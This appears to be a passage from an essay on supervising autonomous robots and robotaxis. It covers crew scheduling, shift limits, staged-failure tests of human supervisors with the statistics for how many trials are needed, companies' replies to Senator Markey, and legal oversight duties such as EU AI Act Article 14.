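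In a separate test, 16 DLR staff did a repair job with a virtual robot. Their average NASA-TLX workload score was 41 with the camera view and 24.5 with the outside view. Most had used the system before, so a crew that last trained months ago might do worse. The outside view also relies on the robot's model of its surroundings. If the model has a rock in the wrong place, the outside view may show it there too, and the astronaut would need to compare it with the real camera image to notice the error.

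Even with the better view, people misidentified about one fault in six. But a robot that is standing still can often wait for help from Earth. Suppose an astronaut needs 15 minutes to solve a fault herself, or five to send a report and later approve the answer from Earth. Asking Earth may leave the robot idle for two hours, but it saves her ten minutes, and on most days her time is scarcer than the robot's. She should deal with a fault herself when it can't wait, such as when a robot has stopped halfway through lifting a battery.

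### A lone supervisor underground

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes Team MARBLE's robots in an underground search contest, where they had a single human supervisor. The team sent in only four robots because, with more, she might not have been able to deal properly with any one robot's problems.

The supervisor spent most of her effort on problems the robots couldn't solve. In the final, one robot could not plan a way through dense fog, so she steered it through using its camera. It then explored several new areas by itself and reported six more objects. She could make this short intervention only because she was free to, whereas a ship's engineer dealing with a flooded compartment would have had to leave the robot in the fog.

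Ships and polar stations need a somewhat different plan from a Mars base. A winter crew in Antarctica can usually consult an expert far sooner than a crew on Mars could, but may wait months for a spare part. The planner for the Antarctic crew can therefore leave more of the diagnosis to people elsewhere, and should put more effort into spares and repair training. A contest run or an afternoon on the ISS can't show how well such a crew would supervise a robot after five months of darkness and broken sleep.

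### When two supervisors work apart

A small crew may also have to split up, with one person in the control room and another in a different module. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people who run two robots together. Eight pairs of students steered a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear plant to find a radiation source, close a valve and rescue a dummy. Each pair did these tasks in three arrangements. A shared screen showed both robots' cameras and several fixed cameras, while separate screens showed each person only their own robot's view.

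| Average result | Together, shared screen | Apart, shared screen | Together, separate screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 seconds | 352 seconds | 385 seconds |
| Collisions per run | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38 | 58 | 42 |
| Trust rating | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Awareness of the partner | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Working apart raised workload by half and lowered trust, even though both people could see everything on the shared screen. Skin conductance and heart rate also indicated higher workload. The shared screen kept them aware of each other, since the drop in awareness from 6.0 to 5.5 was not statistically significant. But pairs had to talk more when apart, using 250 words per run compared with 158 when they sat together with the shared screen, presumably because they could no longer point or see where the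 other person was looking.

The study can't show exactly how far the shared screen made up for distance, because no pair worked apart with separate screens. If the effects of distance and separate screens simply add up, such a pair would take roughly 444 seconds and have a workload score of about 62. The shared screen would then recover about 60% of the lost time but only about 16% of the increase in workload. The true figures could be higher, since a shared screen may help most when people can't lean over to look at each other's screens.

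Kenan and colleagues tested students who steered simulated robots for a few minutes, so the effect may be smaller for people who supervise more autonomous robots. It is still a good reason for two crew members to sit together for a difficult job, or to share a screen when they can't. Sitting together occupies half of a crew of four, so the second person should join only for the difficult part.

### Shifts that a crew of four can't copy

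Robotaxi and truck companies deal with fatigue by limiting hours and replacing tired people. Interiano gives Aurora's hours in a reply to Senator Markey, and the other companies give theirs in their own replies.

| Company | Working hours | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, always away from the desk |
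| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, some overnight | Whenever a person is tired |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | Ten minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |

Aurora's 12 hours include breaks and Tesla's 7.5 do not, so the real gap is less than 4.5 hours. Aurora's pattern averages 42 hours a week over a fortnight. The replies contain no evidence of how well anyone performs at the end of a shift.

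People who steer cars remotely for a living prefer much shorter sessions. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 of them and interviewed four for *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation*. Most worked six to eight hours a day but never drove for more than two hours at a time, and they preferred one-hour sessions. Most took a 10- to 15-minute break every hour. Even so, one felt physically exhausted after a six- or seven-hour day, and another wanted a limit of three two-hour sessions. Steering is harder than giving advice, so these limits are probably stricter than an adviser needs, but they suit an astronaut who has to take direct control of a robot's arm.

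In a 2011 survey of US Air Force crews who flew Predator and Reaper drones, Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas found that long hours, shift work and a shortage of staff were among the main sources of stress. Unlike an air force, a crew on its way to Mars can't recruit more people to share the work.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed day and night takes four people working 42 hours each, which is Aurora's average. A crew of four could do that only if it did nothing else. If each of the four instead has 6.5 hours a day for scheduled work, the crew has 26 hours in total, and watching one robot for 12 hours would take up nearly half of that.

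Several of the companies' measures need no extra people. A crew can keep sessions short, take breaks away from the screen and let anyone stop without blame. May Mobility asks its staff before each shift whether they are well rested, and a crewmate can ask the same question. The most useful measure may come from Zoox, which can reduce the number of taxis available when its supervisors have too much to do. A crew can likewise park two of its three robots when someone is ill.

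Other measures depend on people the crew doesn't have. Waymo can pass a tired person's requests to a colleague. May Mobility's managers watch for fatigue and send people off duty. Motional can send staff out to a car that nobody can help remotely. On a base, the person who takes over may have just finished a night of repairs, so the robot has to let the crew rest by stopping safely until morning.

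Staggered sleep would keep someone awake at all hours, but that person would work alone at night, and the crew would have less time together for jobs that need two people. If everyone sleeps at the same time, the robots must spend those eight hours either stopped or doing work where a failure would cause no harm. The crew also needs to decide which faults justify waking someone. If only 16% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, the robot will wake someone for about five false alarms for every real fault.

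### Put the robot on the crew's timetable

The crew's timetable should include supervision as a task, assigned to a named person who has no other duty at that time. It is hard to decide how long to allow. Suppose a robot's job usually needs 20 minutes of attention, but one run in five needs another hour. The average is 32 minutes, which is more than most runs need and far less than the 80 minutes a bad one takes. Allowing 80 minutes every time would waste an hour on four runs out of five. A better plan is to reserve 20 minutes for supervision and follow it with an hour of work, such as sorting samples, that can be postponed if the robot gets stuck.

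Planners can also schedule the robot's work around the times when the crew can supervise it. If a rover will reach difficult ground 50 minutes into a drive, it should set off 50 minutes before its supervisor is free, and no other robot's work should require her attention then. Long, predictable jobs such as photographing a slope can run while the crew sleep. If the crew send reports to Earth in the evening, they can have answers by breakfast.

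Some jobs shouldn't start when a fault might leave the robot waiting too long for someone to fix it. Suppose everyone is busy with a spacewalk from 13:00 to 19:00. A robot's job takes two hours, a fault takes up to half an hour to fix, and the robot can wait safely for only one hour. The job must start by 10:30 so that it ends by 12:30, leaving time for a repair before the spacewalk. Otherwise, it should start no earlier than 18:00, so that the robot can wait safely until people are free at 19:00. If engineers could make the robot safe to leave for seven hours, the job could start at any time.

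A robot that has stopped safely can still be in the crew's way. While two people are outside, it shouldn't start a job that could leave it stuck in front of the airlock, no matter how long it can safely wait there.

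## Test whether the supervision works

A crew can give its robot a supervisor, a place on the timetable and a safe spot to wait, and still not know whether the supervisor would notice a fault. The crew can't tell from a long run without accidents, because the robot may never have needed the supervisor to intervene.

The more reliable a machine is, the less its accident record shows about its supervisor. Suppose a machine has a dangerous failure once every 5,000 hours on average, and only its supervisor can catch it. A supervisor who catches every failure will get through 2,000 hours without an accident, but one who sleeps through every shift still has a 67% chance of doing so, because that is the chance that no failure occurs. With a machine ten times as reliable, the sleeping supervisor's chance is 96%.

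The letters to Senator Markey, including Interiano's for Aurora, contain records of this kind. Nuro reports 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. Waymo reports that its cars, across 127 million miles, were in 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's figure is good evidence about the service as a whole, but it might be much the same if supervisors got one answer in fifty wrong, as long as those errors rarely led to a crash.

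### Stage the failures

The direct way to find out is to stage failures and see what the supervisor does. The planner first has to write down which failures she is there to catch, what the right response is and how soon it has to come. For a company whose supervisors answer requests from driverless cars, part of the list might look like this, with invented deadlines:

| What the test stages | Right response | Deadline |
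|---|---|---|
| A car asks whether it may pass a bus whose stop arm is half hidden | Keep the car stopped | 30 seconds |
| A car sends no request, but its position has not changed for three minutes | Open its display and find the fault | 2 minutes |
| Twelve cars ask for help within a minute, and one is blocking an ambulance | Deal with that car first | 1 minute |
| The picture freezes just before a request arrives | Ask for a new picture before answering | 20 seconds |
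| The link drops halfway through an answer | Find out what the car did before sending anything else | 1 minute after contact returns |
| An ordinary request with nothing wrong | Let the car proceed | 20 seconds |

The last row is included because a supervisor who stops every car would pass most of the other tests. The second row tests supervisors only at companies that expect them to monitor the fleet. Where staff only answer requests, it tests the software, which has to raise the alert.

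For each trial, the tester records whether the supervisor noticed the problem, how long she took, whether she responded correctly and what happened to her other work meanwhile. A correct response after the deadline counts as a miss. The effect on other work is easy to leave out, but it matters. If she spots the frozen picture but three real cars each wait two minutes while she deals with it, the company learns about its staffing as well as her performance.

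A simulator can stage events that would be too dangerous to stage anywhere else, such as a citywide power cut. But the operator knows she is in a simulator and expects trouble, so some trials have to happen unannounced during ordinary shifts. The tester can put a recorded request into the live queue with no real car attached, so that a wrong answer doesn't move a car. Someone on duty should know about the test and be able to cancel it if real requests start to pile up.

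To test whether the machine signals for help or reaches its fallback state when something fails, someone has to cover a camera or cut the link on a closed track, or disable a thruster in open water, because recordings can't show this. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, recommends something similar for test drivers who sit in the car. Its guide for these drivers includes faults injected on a closed course, and tests of general awareness and attention, before supervised driving on public roads.

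### How many trials are enough

If a supervisor misses a proportion m of failures, the chance that she gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

After 60 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. Whether 5% is good enough depends on how often failures happen. In a fleet with 200 dangerous failures a year, a 5% miss rate would mean ten misses, and a 1% rate would mean two.

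The planner also has to decide beforehand how many misses to allow:

| Misses allowed | Trials to show a miss rate below 5% | Trials to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest trials, but it fails many good teams. A team that misses 2% of failures is well inside a 5% limit, yet it has only a 30% chance of completing 60 trials without a miss. With 124 trials and two misses allowed, its chance of passing is 55%. A manager whose team fails may be tempted to repeat the test until it passes. A team that misses 5% of failures has less than a 5% chance of passing the 60-trial test on a single attempt, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

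All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and trials on the same person often aren't. Suppose one supervisor in ten has never learned what a certain warning means and always misses it, while everyone else always catches it. The overall miss rate is 10%. If 60 supervisors, picked at random, do one trial each, the test will almost certainly expose the problem. If five supervisors do twelve trials each, there is a 59% chance that all five know the warning and the company gets a perfect score. A similar problem arises when the trials are divided among several kinds of failure. If 300 trials are spread evenly over six kinds and the supervisors miss nothing, the miss rate for each kind could still be nearly 6%.

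A company with 300 supervisors could run 300 trials in a day, one per supervisor. A crew of four would need 75 trials each, which at one a week takes almost a year and a half. A crew that small will usually have to accept weaker evidence or do most of its testing in a simulator before leaving.

### Tests that don't damage trust

Staged failures could make a supervisor lose trust in the machine, a danger Bainbridge saw in artificial failures. If a machine makes one serious error in 1,000 jobs and the tests add ten, a supervisor who can't tell real errors from staged ones will think the machine makes serious errors eleven times as often as it does. She may then start checking everything.

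She objects to staged failures that the supervisor takes for real ones. Elsewhere in the same paper, she recommends simulations of rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. A test can respect both points if the company tells its staff that tests happen, without saying when, and tells each supervisor straight after a trial that it was staged. The supervisor can then disregard the trial when judging the machine. Airport security has long worked this way. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns after responding that the weapon was not there.

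It is harder to make staged faults as rare as real ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in images of cluttered bags. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools, but when only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. A supervisor who sees a staged fault every hour will therefore probably catch a larger share of them than she would of real faults that come once a year, so the test will overstate her performance. Making the staged faults rarer takes time. At one per 1,000 requests, a test with 300 staged faults needs 300,000 requests. That would take 15 days at a company that answers 20,000 requests a day, but more than 16 years for a team that answers 50.

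Punishing supervisors for missed tests can also distort the results. Waymo told Senator Markey that it decertifies staff instantly for mistakes and retrains them before they return. That is understandable after a real error, but if a missed test had the same consequence, supervisors might answer "stop" whenever they suspected a test. The company would then be measuring their caution about tests instead of how well they normally supervise.

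### What companies check now

The robotaxi companies say in their letters that they check their supervisors' work. Waymo says it measures correctness and handling time and reviews a sample of events. Tesla audits randomly chosen help requests. May Mobility records its supervisors' screens and turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. Zoox says it regularly tests its staff but doesn't say how. No letter describes testing supervisors with unannounced faults during a live shift, or gives a miss rate.

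Random samples are good for finding common mistakes but poor for finding rare ones. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous to get wrong, an auditor who reviews 500 a month will see such a request about once every ten months. Reviewing requests also can't reveal the times when a car should have asked for help and didn't. Philip Koopman says in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls are a cost concern for the company, and that the safety problem is a car "driving confused without realizing it".

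That article describes the main industry guide, which AVSC (2023) published that November. The guide distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, dispatching, monitoring and customer support. It explains how a car collects data, what should trigger a request and how a person responds, and offers ideas for training. It treats remote assistance as not critical to safety, because the car keeps full responsibility and assistants aren't supposed to notice danger and intervene. That premise gives companies little reason to measure how often assistants miss danger. But an assistant's wrong answer can put people at risk even if nobody expected the assistant to be watching, as the school bus in Austin showed.

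A newer guide from AVSC (2026) covers staff training, qualification and assessment, and the human factors that affect how staff perform. It came out on 25 August 2026, too late for the best-known outside check, which used the 2023 guide.

In that check, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme over several months. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days on site and confirmed that policies and practices followed the guide. In its letter to the senator, Waymo adds that the auditors also covered cybersecurity and checked that staff were assisting rather than driving. Waymo says it was the first company to complete such an audit, and no law required it to.

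An audit of this kind can establish that a company has procedures and that its staff follow them during the audit. It can also catch missing training records or people doing work they aren't certified for, which matters, as the Predator crash showed. But it can't show how often trained, certified people give wrong answers unless somebody measures that, and Waymo's announcement contains no such figure. The Austin error about two months later doesn't prove the audit wrong, since a programme can follow the guide in full and still have an unknown error rate.

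TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, a company's formal, evidence-based argument that its cars are safe enough to run without a driver. The safety case could include results from tests of supervision. For example, a claim that "supervisors miss fewer than 1% of stopped school buses" could rest on 300 trials that an auditor could inspect. Koopman complains in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* that Waymo makes many claims about rigorous practice, but there is no "ongoing independent oversight" to confirm them. A single audit, however thorough, doesn't meet that objection, because staff, software and cities change.

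### The figure that seven companies withheld

Senator Markey asked the companies how often remote sessions happen, for example per mile or per trip, and how many of them change what the vehicle does. The Office of Senator Markey reports that all seven refused to say. Their letters differ in how they put it:

| Company | What it said instead of giving a rate |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and the company is confident in its procedures |
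| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, has no standard definition and could mislead; it is also confidential |
| Motional | Gave the share of one type of request, but no total |
| Nuro | Such details could harm security or privacy, or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question, and cited trade secrets in general |
| Waymo | The raw number is not material, and would help competitors |
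| Zoox | Gave neither a rate nor a reason |

Some of these reasons have merit. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before anyone answers, so a raw count would make them look more dependent on people than they are. May Mobility is right that companies may count differently.

Outsiders still need to know how often cars ask for help, as an invented example shows. One company's cars ask once every 100 miles, and its supervisors get one answer in 10,000 wrong. A second company's cars ask once every 1,000 miles, and its supervisors get one answer in 500 wrong. Over a million miles, the first company gives one wrong answer and the second gives two. The first company makes fewer errors even though its cars ask for help more often, and outsiders need both rates to work that out. They also need the rate of requests to judge whether Waymo's 70 supervisors could handle an unusually busy day.

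The Office of Senator Markey gives a broader reason, that the public can't judge claims about autonomy without knowing how much human help the cars get. That is fair, though it concerns honest marketing more than safety. For safety, the more useful figures would be the share of requests that a person answered, and the shares of those answers that changed the car's plan and that were wrong.

The senator also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential. Tesla did not address the question in its letter of 26 March 2026, although two of its cars had by then hit things while under remote control. Waymo and Zoox say they keep the descriptions in their federal crash reports public, which helps, but those reports leave out mistakes that ended without a crash.

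Confidentiality is a reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason not to tell a regulator. Aurora offered the senator's office a private briefing. A regulator could define the terms, collect the figures in confidence and publish those that allow a fair comparison.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, according to the text reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's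 summary, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 implies more than putting a supervisor on the rota. But the article sets no limit on how often a supervisor may miss a failure, and supervisors who are well aware of automation bias can still give in to it. A provider could try to comply with a good display and a training course, without ever staging a failure to test whether the supervisor catches it.

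These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October, so companies still lack an agreed European way to show that oversight is effective.

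Article 14 will apply only indirectly, if at all, to most machines that need remote supervision. The Act leaves the detailed rules for cars, aircraft and ships' equipment to the laws of each sector, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment added machinery to this group. A separate EU regulation already covers fully automated vehicles. According to DGITM (2024), the French transport directorate, it requires a description of what triggers a request to a remote person and how the vehicle and that person interact, and it forbids that person to drive. Describing the arrangement is useful, but it is only a first step towards testing it.

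The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to introduce a voluntary code for autonomous ships, followed by a mandatory one taking effect in 2032. Its safety committee agreed in 2023 that every such ship must have a human master responsible for it, who need not be on board. Drafts of the code also set goals, and an owner would have to show that the whole arrangement, including the control centre on shore, could meet them. How strict this requirement is will depend on what each country accepts as proof.

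The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. NHTSA (2026) put remote assistance on the agenda of a public meeting and listed delay, cybersecurity and the supervisor's situation awareness among the new safety problems. California has training requirements for remote assistants, which Zoox says it meets, and the proposed federal drone rule would create a supervisory role. Training people or assigning them a supervisory role does not show whether they would catch a failure.

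| Rule or proposal | Requires a person? | Requires evidence that supervision works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, competent and trained | Partly: the design must allow effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no test of the overseer |
| EU rule for fully automated vehicles | Only if the safety concept uses one | A description of requests and responses |
| International code for autonomous ships | Yes, a responsible master | Possibly, through goals the owner must show it meets |
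| US federal law on remote assistance | No standard | No standard |
| Wansley's proposal | Leaves companies flexibility | Yes, through audits and simulations |

The proposal in the last row comes closest to the tests described here. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, makes it in his essay *Backroom Drivers*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026). Wansley argues that remote staff have a safety-critical role whether they steer or only advise, which contradicts the premise of the 2023 industry guide. He wants regulators to expose unreasonable risks before they cause harm but let companies decide how to manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, which would presumably keep cars out of an area during a crisis.

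In an adversarial audit, unlike Waymo's, the auditors would choose the faults themselves and try to make the supervision fail. An emergency simulation could replay the San Francisco blackout, including the surge in requests and the hotline calls, before a company adds another thousand cars. The company knows its weak points far better than a regulator does and has little reason to disclose them, so the regulator would need access to the logs of past requests to choose good tests. It would also have to keep the tests secret until they had run. It could still publish results from which competitors would learn almost nothing, such as two misses in 628 staged requests.
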